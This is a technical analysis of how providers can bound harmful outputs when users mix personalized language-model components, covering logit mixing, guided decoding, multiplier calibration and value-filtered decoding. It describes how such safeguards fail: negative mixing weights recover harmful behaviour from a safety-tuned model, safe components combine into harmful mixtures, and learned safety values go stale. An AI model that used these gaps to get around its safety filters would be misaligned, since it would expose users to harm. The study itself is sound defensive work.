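Shi and colleagues derive a lower bound on Z as a step in proving their Theorem 4, which covers imperfectly tuned components. The theorem assumes that each component's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal value, and that KL(π_ref ‖ πᵢ) is at most C for both the actual and the ideal components. The mixture then falls short of the best policy for the averaged objective by at most 2e^C · L, which is about 0.54 when L = 0.1 and C = 1. However, the averaged objective can itself be harmful. In the three-response example, if the components are perfectly tuned, L is zero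 and the theorem guarantees no shortfall, even though half the responses are harmful.

The intermediate step is more useful for safety. It shows that Z ≥ e^(−C), so the mixture's harm rate is at most τe^C. A 2% limit becomes 2.2% if C = 0.1, 5.4% if C = 1, and 40% if C = 3. In the three-response example, C is 3.28 and the bound is 53%, close to the actual 50.3%. The divergence is an average over the reference model's responses, so the provider can estimate it by sampling from that model and scoring the samples with each component. One estimate per component covers every mixture with non-negative weights that sum to one. But C has to hold for every prompt, and ordinary tuning penalizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(πᵢ ‖ π_ref), which can be small when C is large.

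### One token at a time

These results apply to a policy that rescales the probabilities of whole responses. Its normalizer is impractical to compute, so programs instead mix and rescale the probabilities at each token. Both Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues describe this as an approximation.

At each step, the program divides by a normalizer Z_t, which measures how much the components overlap on the next token. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, state the exact relation between the two policies:

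π_whole(y) = π_token(y) · (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)/Z.

For the token-by-token version, the bound on harm therefore has the product of the normalizers in its denominator, instead of Z. If every normalizer is at least 0.99, the bound can still grow by a factor of up to 1/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 7.5, over a 200-token response, which turns a 2% limit into a 15% limit. With normalizers of 0.999, the limit would rise to only 2.4%. A normalizer of 0.99 doesn't require much disagreement between the components. An equal mixture has one when there are two possible tokens and one component gives them probabilities of 57% and 43% while the other gives them 43% and 57%.

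The bound describes the worst case, and actual harm rates may be much lower. The program already computes each normalizer, so the provider can easily record them. The provider can then estimate Z for the whole-response policy by multiplying the normalizers within each generated response and averaging the products. The token-by-token bound depends on the smallest product along any harmful response, which a sample of ordinary responses may miss.

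Hamidieh and colleagues measured the gap between the two policies on small models tuned for features such as readability and varied vocabulary, none of which concerned harm. The KL divergence from the token-by-token policy to the whole-response policy was between 0.62 and 2.72 for 96-token responses. Even a divergence of 0.62 would allow a harm rate of 2% under one policy and 31% under the other. But switching policies hardly changed the average reward in these experiments. The team also trained a model directly on each combined reward. In all six settings, the token-by-token mixture was closer to that model than the whole-response policy was.

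### A zero is a veto, but a small number is not

If a component with positive mixing weight assigns a response zero probability, the product is also zero. This also holds when mixing one token at a time, because a response with zero probability must contain a token to which the component assigns zero probability given the tokens before it. A single component with a strict rule against certain text can therefore keep that text out of every mixture in which the component has positive weight.

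Ordinary language models don't assign probabilities of zero, and very small probabilities have little effect when a component's weight is low. Suppose one component gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million. With a weight of 0.1, it contributes a factor of 0.000001^0.1, or about 0.25, so it reduces the response's score only fourfold before rescaling.

A provider can give unlikely or forbidden tokens zero probability by removing them from each component's list before mixing. But if the components have no permitted token in common at some point, every product is zero and the program can't continue without a fallback, such as a fixed refusal.

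### Averaging the probabilities instead

Averaging the next-token probabilities themselves at each token is not a safe way to avoid these problems. Averaging the probabilities of whole responses would be safe, because it is equivalent to the random draw.

Two components might each always respond harmlessly to a dangerous request. The concise component always answers "No." The playful component always begins with "Sure" and continues with an absurd, harmless recipe. But if the response already began with "Sure", the concise component would continue with brief, accurate instructions, and if it began with "No", the playful component would continue with "problem!" and give the real instructions.

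With equal weights, the first word is "No" half the time and "Sure" half the time. After either word, the program has a 50% chance of continuing as the other component would. As a result, half the responses are harmful, although neither component produces harmful responses alone. Testing the components separately wouldn't reveal this, because each one would continue only from its own opening.

Logit mixing can't produce a first word in this example, because each component gives the other's opening a probability of zero. If the components are slightly less certain, mixing can produce a full response, which may be harmful. Suppose each component chooses its usual opening 99% of the time and, after either opening, its usual continuation 99% of the time. Each component alone is then harmful 1.98% of the time, which is within the limit, but an equal logit mixture is harmful 50% of the time.

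*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) compares ways of combining models over whole strings of text. In its experiments, averaging probabilities did no better than the models it combined, while methods that favor agreement between models improved accuracy more reliably. The random draw is safe, but it can't improve on the models it draws from either.

### What happened with real models

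The 2024 experiments by Shi and colleagues used models far less capable than today's, but they remain some of the most direct evidence on logit mixing and safety. The team mixed the logits of the same three versions of Llama 2 7B whose weights it had merged, tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and used the same ten proportions.

The logit mixtures scored above the weighted average of their components on harmlessness in nine of the ten cases, compared with three for merging. The exception was the mixture with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, which scored −0.84 compared with a weighted average of −0.71. All ten logit mixtures scored higher on harmlessness than the corresponding merged models. On helpfulness, eight of the ten scored below the weighted average. Logit mixing therefore favored harmlessness, while merging had favored helpfulness. By the user's own weighted reward, logit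 mixing was better in seven cases and merging in three.

The team also tuned two versions of Alpaca-7B on human comparisons from the BeaverTails project, one for better answers and the other for safer ones. Logit mixing generally achieved better tradeoffs between the two goals than merging, but slightly worse ones than training a separate model for each weighting of the goals. The test used only 200 prompts and average scores, so it can't show whether any mixture met a 2% limit.

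A third experiment combined models of different sizes, which merging cannot do. CodeTülu-2-7B was tuned for programming, Tülu-2-HH-13B for safety and Tülu-2-Ultra-13B for general answer quality. On ToxiGen, the test of toxic language, they scored 5%, 0% and 1.1% respectively, where lower is better here.

| Weights on coding, safety and quality | Weighted average of the components' toxicity | Toxicity of the mixture | Programming score of the mixture |
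|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 22.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 3.2% | 0.63% | 35.4 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 3.9% | 0.58% | 45.1 |

All three mixtures were far less toxic than the weighted average, even when the safety model had only a tenth of the weight. This would make sense if the coding model's toxic responses were ones the other two rated very unlikely. A mixture can also score outside the range of its components. On programming, the separate models scored between 26.2 and 41.7, but the nearly equal mixture scored 22.0. On a reasoning test, the same mixture scored 55.7, well above the best component's 49.4. Harm rates could also fall outside the components' range.

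Hamidieh and colleagues studied logit mixing in 2026 as a way to predict the result of training on a new combination of rewards. They tuned one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, using harmful requests for about half of the training prompts. They then trained models directly on three weighted sums of the rewards and compared these models with the mixtures. With the known weights, the median mixture's gain in reward differed from the directly trained model's by 22%. When they instead estimated the weights from a small set of scored responses, the difference was 7%.

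However, a mixture can match a trained model's reward without matching its behavior. The same team also ran experiments with models tuned on fixed pairs of responses. The mixtures came close to the trained model's reward, but most were further from its policy than the untuned reference model was. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that a rare response missing from the scored set can make the prediction badly wrong without affecting their measure of its reliability. They have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures, such as the harmful responses that make up a 2% harm rate.

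All of these safety experiments included a component tuned for safety and gave it some weight in the mixtures. The concise and playful components both meet a limit on harm, but neither is rewarded for being safer than that limit requires. The favorable results are therefore weak evidence about a mixture of those two, and none of the experiments tested for a harmful response that scores well on both rewards.

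### Weights below zero

The formula also works with negative weights, which subtract what a component learned. With weights of 2 and −1, the mixture's safety multiplier is 2λ₁ − λ₂, which is −2 if λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 10. The mixture then behaves as if it had been tuned to seek harm.

Shi and colleagues tried this with the two Alpaca models, giving the safer one a negative weight and the helpful one enough weight to bring the sum to one:

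| Weight on the safer model | Harmlessness | Change from the row above | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.26 | – | 7.28 |
| −1 | −11.96 | −3.70 | 7.45 |
| −2 | −13.47 | −1.51 | 8.59 |
| −3 | −13.78 | −0.31 | 8.68 |
| −4 | −14.88 | −1.10 | 7.49 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, and most at the first. Unlike the merged models, the logit mixtures still produced readable, harmful answers at the most extreme weights. The researchers point out that this doesn't require training a harmful model, because a model tuned to avoid harm already contains the necessary information.

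Hölder's inequality requires non-negative weights, so the overlap bound doesn't apply when a weight is negative. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one harmful and one harmless, and that a playful component gives the harmful one 2% of the time and a very careful component gives it 0.01% of the time. With weights of 2 and −1, the mixture's odds of harm are (0.02/0.98)² divided by 0.0001/0.9999, or about 4.2, which is a harm rate of 81%. Lowering the careful component's harm rate further would raise the mixture's.

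A provider can reject negative weights from users, but an automatic procedure may also produce them. Hamidieh and colleagues fit their weights by regression, which can return negative values, so they penalized negative weights in some experiments and excluded them in others.

Positive weights that add up to more than one give the reference model a negative weight, which is equivalent to tuning with a smaller β. Hamidieh and colleagues sometimes scaled up their weights this way because the mixtures were otherwise too mild. In the three-response example, giving both components a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 raises the harm rate from 50% to 67%. Scaling can instead reduce harm if the mixture's penalty for it already outweighs the reward. When Liu and colleagues gave their aligned model a weight of 10, it still advised against making a fake credit card, but its text started to become incoherent.

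### Declining to answer when the components disagree

Low overlap makes a mixture dangerous because of the rescaling. When no response is likely under both components, the program enlarges whatever small probabilities are left until they sum to one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a sampler that can decline to answer instead. It works on whole responses:

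1. Pick one of the k components at random and have it write a response.
2. Calculate the probability of that response under every component.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the response is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

The harm rate is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest components, however harmful the others are. If there are two components, with s = 1 and R = 1, the sampler is no more harmful than the safer component, so it would meet the provider's limit without any test of the mixture.

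In the three-response example, the sampler would accept only about 2% of the drafts, because a and b are each very unlikely under one of the components. The harm rate would be 2%, as guaranteed, but the user would get no answer 98% of the time, and 99% of the answers they did get would be harmful. Raising R to 3 would produce more answers but raise the harm rate to 5.9%.

Kalai and colleagues designed the method for a different threat, a deliberately corrupted component. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources produced pictures containing a hidden credit card number. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. The sampler never returned one with s = 2, though it abstained 37% of the time with R = 1 and never with R = 4. Language is harder, because the overlap between models may shrink exponentially as responses get longer. The method also has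 no mixing weights, so a user who wanted mostly jokes would get the same distribution of answers as one who wanted mostly short replies.

Other successors keep the user's weights but rely more on separate scores. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines model merging with value models that adjust the merged model's logits as it generates text. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) scores candidate continuations and chooses among them, with adjustable weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Across those weights, its method gave the best balance of the three among six decoding methods. The user can still trade harmlessness for helpfulness or honesty in that system, but a provider that already scores the text for harm could prevent the user from changing the weight on that score.

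## Guiding decoding with a personal reward and a shared safety score

In guided decoding, a provider can let users set the weights on their personal rewards while keeping the weight on a safety score fixed. The provider would like to train the safety score once and use it for everyone. But the score usually predicts how the reference model would finish a response, and a personal reward changes how the response ends.

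### The rule for a single token

For each candidate token y_t, the program computes

log π_ref(y_t) + (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + λV)/β.

It then converts these numbers into probabilities as usual. R₁ and R₂ score the partial response, including the candidate token, for conciseness and playfulness. The safety value function V is the probability that the finished response will be harmless if the reference model writes the rest. The user's preferences determine w₁ and w₂, and the provider sets λ. If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and a harmless one has a cost of 0, V is one minus the expected cost, so adding λV has the same effect as subtracting λ times the expected cost.

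The rule combines two rules that researchers have studied separately. Chittepu and colleagues state the version with a single reward, and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes the version with only a safety value.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference model and equally good for the user, but one has a safety value of 0.99 and the other 0.79. With λ = 5 and β = 1, the safer token becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. Since V lies between 0 and 1, the safety term can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e^(λ/β), about 148 here. Unless the provider caps the personal reward, a large enough reward can always outweigh the safety term.

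### Learning the safety value

A developer can learn V from the reference model's own responses:

1. The reference model writes many complete responses.
2. A person or an automatic judge labels each one harmless or harmful.
3. The developer cuts the responses off at various points and gives every fragment the label of the finished response.
4. A classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and the fragment.

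Similar fragments can have harmless or harmful endings, so the classifier's best prediction is the probability of a harmless ending. Chittepu and colleagues trained value functions that score every possible next token in one pass, which greatly reduces the computation needed at each step.

The exponential in the rule magnifies errors in V. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within η of the true value, the total variation distance between the intended and actual next-token probabilities is at most tanh(λη/2) when β = 1. With λ = 5 and η = 0.05, up to 12 percentage points of probability can move to the wrong tokens at a single step. This is one reason they prefer a hard filter, which forbids low-value tokens and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

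### How a personal reward makes the safety value stale

Now suppose the playful user's response has reached a point from which the reference model would finish harmlessly 99% of the time. The harmful ending happens to be funnier, and the playfulness reward gives it 5 more points than the harmless one. With β = 1, perfect guidance toward that reward multiplies the odds of the harmful ending by e⁵, about 148:

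(0.01/0.99) × 148 ≈ 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean a 60% chance of harm, but the safety value for this prefix is still 0.99. The classifier may predict the reference model's behavior perfectly, but its prediction doesn't apply here because the words are no longer sampled from the reference model alone.

The staleness disappears at the end of a response because nothing remains to be written. If a single token decides between the two endings, V is 0 for one and 1 for the other under any policy, and the safety term counts in full. A multiplier of 4.3 then brings the harm rate back to 2%, while a multiplier of 2 leaves it at 17%. Before that token, however, V is 0.99, so the safety term does little to steer decoding away from the harmful path. If the harmful content builds up over many tokens, V may fall only after part of it is already in the text.

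A provider can check whether the value function is stale. Einbinder and colleagues use the fact that V is a martingale under the reference model, meaning that its average over the possible next tokens equals its current value. So across the reference model's responses, the average V at the tenth token should match the share that end harmless. If guided responses have an average V of 0.99 at that token but a harmless share of 0.40, guidance has made the value function stale.

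Relearning V from the guided model's responses would correct it, but this requires new responses for every set of mixing weights, because each set produces a different guided model. Another method avoids generating new text by reusing the reference model's responses and weighting each one by e^(r/β), where r is the user's combined reward. Under perfect guidance, the weighted share of harmless continuations is the correct new value of V. However, the estimate can be very noisy. In the example, about ten of 1,000 stored continuations would be harmful, and those ten would account for 60% of the total weight.

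### Why separately learned values don't add up

The developer could also try to avoid staleness by learning each value function from a model tuned for that objective. The playfulness value would describe how a playful model finishes a response, and the safety value would describe how a careful model finishes it. But adding these values doesn't give the value of the combined objective.

Adding values works if the same policy finishes the response in every case, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) uses this property to calculate an existing policy's value on a new combination of rewards. Values learned from the reference model's continuations therefore add up exactly, but they don't account for how guidance changes the rest of the response. Values learned from separately tuned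 models are up to date for those models, but each assumes that a different policy finishes the response.

Suppose the reference model chooses between two openings with equal probability. After opening A, half the endings are playful and harmful, with a playfulness score of 4 and a safety score of −4. The other half are dull and harmless, and score 0 on both. After opening B, every ending is mildly playful and harmless, with a playfulness score of 2 and a safety score of 0. Both objectives have a weight of one half, and β = 1. The value of an opening under a perfectly tuned policy is then the logarithm of the average of e^score over the reference model's endings for that opening.

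| Opening | Playfulness value | Safety value | Average of the two values | True value for the combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.33 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Opening A scores well for playfulness because a playful model would take the harmful ending, and fairly well for safety because a careful model would avoid it, but no single response can do both. A program that averages the two values chooses A 58% of the time. The two endings after A tie on the combined score, so half of those responses are harmful, and the overall harm rate is 29%. With the true values, the program chooses A only 27% of the time, and the harm rate is 13%.

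Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied this problem in robots by training separate skills and averaging their value functions. The resulting robot stacked Lego blocks while avoiding a tower. They acknowledge that the average is not generally the value function for the combined task, but they prove a bound on the resulting loss. The loss is small if the separate policies mostly agree, or if each is indifferent to what the other prefers. The bound covers the combined reward, so it doesn't limit how often the robot hits the tower.

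Hunt and colleagues call the averaged value "optimistic", because it is never lower than the true value, and they derive the exact correction. In text generation, where choosing a token has no random consequences, their correction reduces to

true value = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + β log Z.

Here V₁ and V₂ are the separately learned values, and Z is the overlap between how the two tuned models finish the response. The same quantity limits harm in logit mixing. For opening A, Z is 0.27 and its logarithm is −1.33, which lowers the average from 1.33 to 0.

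The correction depends on the mixing weights, so the developer would have to learn it for the whole range of weights. Hunt and colleagues add that the correction becomes much harder to estimate with more than two objectives. The running example has three: conciseness, playfulness and safety.

They also propose a pessimistic alternative. For each possible action, it calculates the score every existing policy would get on the combined objective by continuing from there, and uses the highest score. The resulting policy is at least as good as every existing one on that objective. In the running example, the provider would have to find out how often the concise and playful models each finish a given fragment harmlessly. The guarantee still concerns reward minus a penalty, so a large gain in playfulness could offset some harm.

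### Calibrating the safety multiplier

If λ has to depend on the personal reward, the provider needs a way to find the right number. Chittepu and colleagues developed one called Lagrangian Reward Augmentation. It scores whole responses by r − λc and chooses λ so that the average cost meets a budget τ. For a fixed λ, the best policy has the usual closed form, with r − λc as the reward. Substituting it into the constrained problem leaves a function of λ alone, known as the dual:

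g(λ) = β · average over prompts of log E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ,

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. The right λ is the one that minimizes g. Its slope is

g′(λ) = τ − (expected cost at λ),

so at a minimum above zero the expected cost equals the budget. The slope itself increases at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost divided by β. Variance can't be negative, so g is convex, and the expected cost can only fall or stay the same as λ rises. Raising λ takes probability from responses with above-average cost and gives it to the others.

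A binary search will therefore find λ. In the example with the funny harmful ending, the harm rate is 1% at λ = 5, below the 2% budget, so the program tries 2.5 and gets 11%. It then tries 3.75, which yields 3.4%, and 4.375, which yields 1.85%, and so on until it settles near 4.3. To estimate these rates, the program needs only responses from the reference model, and it reweights those responses for each λ.

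Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes in total. To guard against differences between calibration prompts and real ones, they used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers.

They also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the right one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But the error bound is extremely loose, so the practical evidence comes from the experiments. For example, with 20 responses per prompt, rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and multipliers up to 1, the part of the bound on the slope's error that comes from the limited number of responses is about 345, although the slope can't be larger than 2.

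In those experiments, the program generated 20 responses to each prompt and returned the one with the highest r − λc. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B with several budgets.

| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | – |

The average cost stayed within every budget that the method could meet. Multipliers rose steeply near the strictest budget it could meet, because the method can only choose among responses that the reference model writes. If nearly all of those are too harmful, no multiplier helps. For Qwen-2.5-3B with a budget of 0.8, the calibrated multiplier was 2.0.

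These costs don't measure harm rates. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model to rank pairs of responses by harmfulness, so its zero point does not separate harmful from harmless responses. A provider with a 2% limit on harmful responses would need a calibrated classifier or human labels instead.

On 1,024 test prompts, choosing among 20 responses with the calibrated multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the Llama model's weights unchanged. Safe RLHF, which builds the constraint into training, did better still. The methods that guided every token were more harmless than the reference model but less helpful. The best of them used a learned value function. ARGS did worse, probably because it scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones.

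### Whole responses and single tokens

Chittepu and colleagues state that their calibrated multiplier is exact for the ideal policy over whole responses but is a heuristic in token-by-token guidance. The exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation.

The difference can be large. Suppose the reference model begins a harmful response 1% of the time, and such responses always earn a reward of 5. Its harmless responses earn 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. With β = 1 and λ = 2.45, the ideal policy is harmful 2% of the time. A token-by-token rule that uses average values assigns the harmful opening a value of 5 − 2.45 = 2.55 and the harmless opening a value of 0.4. The 0.4 is low because the reference model seldom reaches the harmless ending that earns 4, and it doesn't reflect that guidance would later raise that ending's probability to 86%. The resulting harm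 rate is 8%, four times the budget.

Choosing the best of several whole responses also departs slightly from the ideal policy. In the example with the funny harmful ending, the calibrated multiplier is 4.3, so the harmful ending still scores 0.7 more than the harmless one. A program that always picks the highest score will return the harmful ending whenever it appears among the 20 samples, which happens 18% of the time. The measured costs for Llama stayed within budget, so this evidently wasn't a serious problem there, but it could be for a user whose favorite responses tend to be harmful. A simple fix is to pick among the 20 at random, with probabilities proportional to e^((r − λc)/β). This matches the calculation used in calibration and gives a harm rate of 1.9% in this example.

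The reward r appears inside the dual, so λ needs a new calibration for each new personal reward. The program can reuse the calibration responses and their costs. If the user only changes the weights on existing rewards, it can also reuse the reward scores and repeat only the search. At the speed Chittepu and colleagues report, a search takes about a hundredth of a second, so calibrating λ separately for every user looks practical.

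A provider that wants one multiplier for everyone could use the largest that any user needs, since raising the multiplier never worsens the ideal policy's safety score. Calibrating only for users who want pure concision or pure playfulness wouldn't find that value. In the earlier example with three possible responses, a user who weighted the two equally needed about twice the multiplier that either of those users did.

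### Holding harmlessness above a threshold

*Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the same multiplier for every prompt, whereas SITAlign, the method proposed in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), calculates a new one at every token. SITAlign maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected score on another, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. This approach comes from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people often maximize what matters most to them and accept anything good enough on other criteria.

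At each step, the program takes ten likely tokens from a baseline model and samples continuations to estimate how each token would affect every reward. It then computes the multipliers and uses them to reweight the tokens. A personal reward that favored harmful endings would lead to a larger safety multiplier, so the provider wouldn't have to calibrate one beforehand.

The threshold is weaker because the continuations come from baseline models, ideally one tuned for each reward. If a model tuned for harmlessness supplies the safety estimate, the estimate measures whether a careful model could still finish the response well, not whether the guided model will. This makes the estimate optimistic in the same way as in the example with two openings.

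The method also approximates the multipliers, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long. It replaces the dual with a quadratic approximation around a multiplier of zero. In the example where the harm rate is 60% without a penalty, this gives a multiplier of about 2.4 instead of 4.3, and a harm rate of 12% instead of 2%.

The paper proves two bounds on how far the method falls short of the optimum. Both apply to the Lagrangian, which adds the main reward to a weighted measure of how well the response meets the threshold. In that sum, a high reward can offset a missed threshold, so neither bound limits the probability of harm.

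On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions about harmful topics, SITAlign beat logit mixing by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated a response at least as helpful as the baseline model's. Logit mixing did better on harmlessness. The experiment's threshold required responses to be at least as harmless as the baseline's in half of the comparisons, so a method could meet it and still produce very harmful responses if the baseline is harmful.

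The same paper tests how reward scores relate to actual harm. A reward model scored Zephyr-7B's responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. The paper cites this result as a reason to stop maximizing harmlessness beyond such a threshold. But almost 10% of the responses that meet the threshold may be harmful, so it is much too low for a provider with a 2% limit.

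### Removing a harmful direction before guidance

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, put safety ahead of personal preferences in a different way. They describe their approach as hard constraints that remove harmful continuations, followed by guidance among the safe ones that remain. The actual method is softer than this suggests. They tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, subtract the original parameters to find the direction of change, and keep only the largest changes. They then move the original model the opposite way:

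θ_safer = θ_ref − k(θ_harmful − θ_ref),

where k sets the size of the step. This is weight merging with a negative weight on a harmful component, which lies outside the range that the linear-connectivity condition for merging covers. Every token also keeps a probability above zero, so the method doesn't rule out any response. Banerjee and colleagues support it with experiments, not with a safety proof.

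The second step uses one scorer for five qualities: sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental attitude, truthfulness and helpfulness. The user gives each a weight. During training, improving one quality can worsen another, so the procedure removes the part of each update that directly conflicts with the others. The training data come from about 23,500 prompts, each with two responses. The researchers tried to keep harmful text out of both responses, so the scorer learns to rank one safe response above another. A provider could filter the training data for a playfulness reward in the same way, which would make the reward less likely to give harmful jokes high scores.

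The table shows how often Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to harmful requests from five test sets. In the first column, the model received the user's preferences only as text in the prompt.

| Test set | Preferences in the prompt | Harmful direction removed | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 50% | 39% | 31% |
| NicheHazardQA | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| HarmEval | 28% | 15% | 6% |
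| ProsocialBench | 19% | 17% | 8% |

Preference guidance reduced harm on every test set, even after the first step had reduced it. The kinds of preferences involved probably explain this, since sensitivity and empathy discourage many harmful answers, while playfulness might not. Within HEx-PHI, however, guidance raised the rate of harmful responses to malware requests from 47% to 53%. That category has about 30 requests, so the difference is two responses and could be chance.

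The base model mattered far more than the guidance did. None of the Mistral results would meet a 2% limit. Llama-3-8B already refused most of these requests, and guidance reduced its rate of harmful responses on HEx-PHI from 2.3% to 0.3%, or from about seven responses to one. One harmful response on a test of this size is few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, though only for requests like these.

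Annotators also chose preference weights to suit each category of harmful request, usually giving truthfulness the most weight. The results are limited evidence about users who choose unsuitable weights, such as putting all the weight on helpfulness and none on sensitivity when asking about self-harm.

ProSocialAlign allows preferences to be adjusted at decoding time, and its evaluation measures harm directly. *EXACT*, which personalizes by adding attributes such as "concise" or "formal" to the prompt, does not measure harm directly in its main experiments. Those experiments measure how well the method predicts which of two responses a user preferred, and how often an automatic judge finds its output a better match for the user. With Llama-3.1-8B, prediction accuracy on a dataset of user choices rose from 57.2% to 66.6%. The paper recommends safety guardrails that apply regardless of personalization,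 but does not test any.

EXACT picks three attributes from a list of 42 (11,480 possible sets) by looking up the user's most similar earlier request, so the same user can get different attributes for different topics. Adding these attributes to the prompt changes how the model finishes its responses, as a personal reward does, so a safety value learned without them can become inaccurate.

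## Filtering what the mixture may say

A large personal reward can outweigh a safety score, but it cannot override a hard filter, which forbids any token whose safety value is too low. The filter relies on the reference model's safety values, which can become inaccurate under a personal mixture. A filter with exact safety values would work for any mixture, but one with learned values can fail.

### The rule and its safety floor

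Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues proposed in 2026, repeats three steps for each token:

1. Compute the safety value V of the response so far with each candidate token added.
2. Give every candidate with V below the threshold v a probability of zero.
3. Rescale the other probabilities so that they sum to one, and pick a token.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and safety values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. With a threshold of v = 0.9, the filter forbids the third token, and the other two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. Among rules that never pick a token below the threshold, this one stays closest to the original probabilities in KL divergence.

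Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for the reference model, a response continued from any point the filtered model reaches will end harmless with a probability of at least v. Every token the filtered model picks has a value of at least v, where the value is the chance of a harmless ending if the filter were switched off at that point. Leaving the filter on can only help, because removing tokens with values below v raises the average value of those that remain.

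### Needless interventions

A response's safety value can dip below v and recover. The filter then changes a response that would have been harmless anyway. For a prompt that the reference model answers harmlessly with probability p, this happens to at most the following share of its harmless responses:

v/(1 − v) · (1 − p)/p.

If p = 0.98, the bound is 2% at v = 0.5 and 18% at v = 0.9. At v = 0.98 it reaches 100% and no longer limits anything.

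The proof tracks the odds of harm as the response grows, divided by the odds at the start. Among responses that end harmless, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. V falls below v only if the ratio exceeds ((1 − v)/v) · (p/(1 − p)), so the chance of that is at most the reciprocal of this number.

The bound assumes exact safety values. When the values are learned, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by calibration instead. They let the model respond to a sample of prompts, keep only the harmless responses, and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then choose the highest threshold that would interrupt no more than a chosen share α of these responses, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 harmless responses and α = 25%, the threshold may interrupt at most 214. This keeps the probability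 of interrupting a new harmless response at or below α, however poor the classifier is. It does not limit harm, since a classifier that gave every response the same score would pass calibration without catching any harmful responses.

### What the filter achieved

The researchers tested the method on Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. Their classifier is a small network that reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. They trained the classifier on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 responses to each prompt, which Llama-3.1-8B labeled safe or unsafe.

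The table shows results for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Without the filter, 16% of responses were harmful.

| Permitted needless interventions (α) | Harmful responses | Helpful responses | Responses left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 10.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 6.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
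| 65% | 4.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 4.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The lowest harm rate the researchers reached was 4%, twice the provider's limit, and reaching it meant needlessly changing up to 65% of the harmless responses. The mildest setting did not measurably improve safety.

Still, the filter did better than the softer rule that multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV). At comparable settings, the filter lowered the harm rate on PKU-SafeRLHF from 24% to 6.5%, while the softer rule lowered it to 20.5%. On BeaverTails, the filter lowered the rate from 14% to 7.5%, and the softer rule lowered it to 11.5%. The softer rule and the two other steering methods in the comparison also changed every response.

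The loss of helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge was instructed to count a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if that meant helping with a crime. Some of the drop is therefore what a safety filter should produce. In one example, a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, and the filtered model offered advice on appraising and collecting jewelry.

Llama-3.1-8B also graded the final results, so any consistent error would have passed into the classifier and gone undetected in the evaluation. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 91.4% of 280 responses.

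### Why an exact filter works for any mixture

If the provider applies the same filter to a mixture, the mixture supplies the next-token probabilities, and the filter still uses the reference model's safety values. If those values are exact, no finished response can be harmful.

The program never runs out of permitted tokens, because the safety value of an unfinished response is the average of the values after each possible next token. If that average is at least v, at least one next token leads to a value of at least v. The same holds after each permitted token the program picks, until the response ends.

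A finished response has a value of 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The filter also checks the last token, so a response that passes has a value of at least v. If v is above zero, that value must be 1, so the response is harmless.

Neither part of the argument depends on how the mixture ranks the permitted tokens, so it applies whether the provider merged weights, mixed logits or added a personal reward. This is an inference from the definitions, as Einbinder and colleagues prove their theorems only for the reference model. The argument also implies that their safety floor of v is lower than it needs to be, because with exact values any threshold above zero rules out harm completely. Raising the threshold only makes the filter act earlier.

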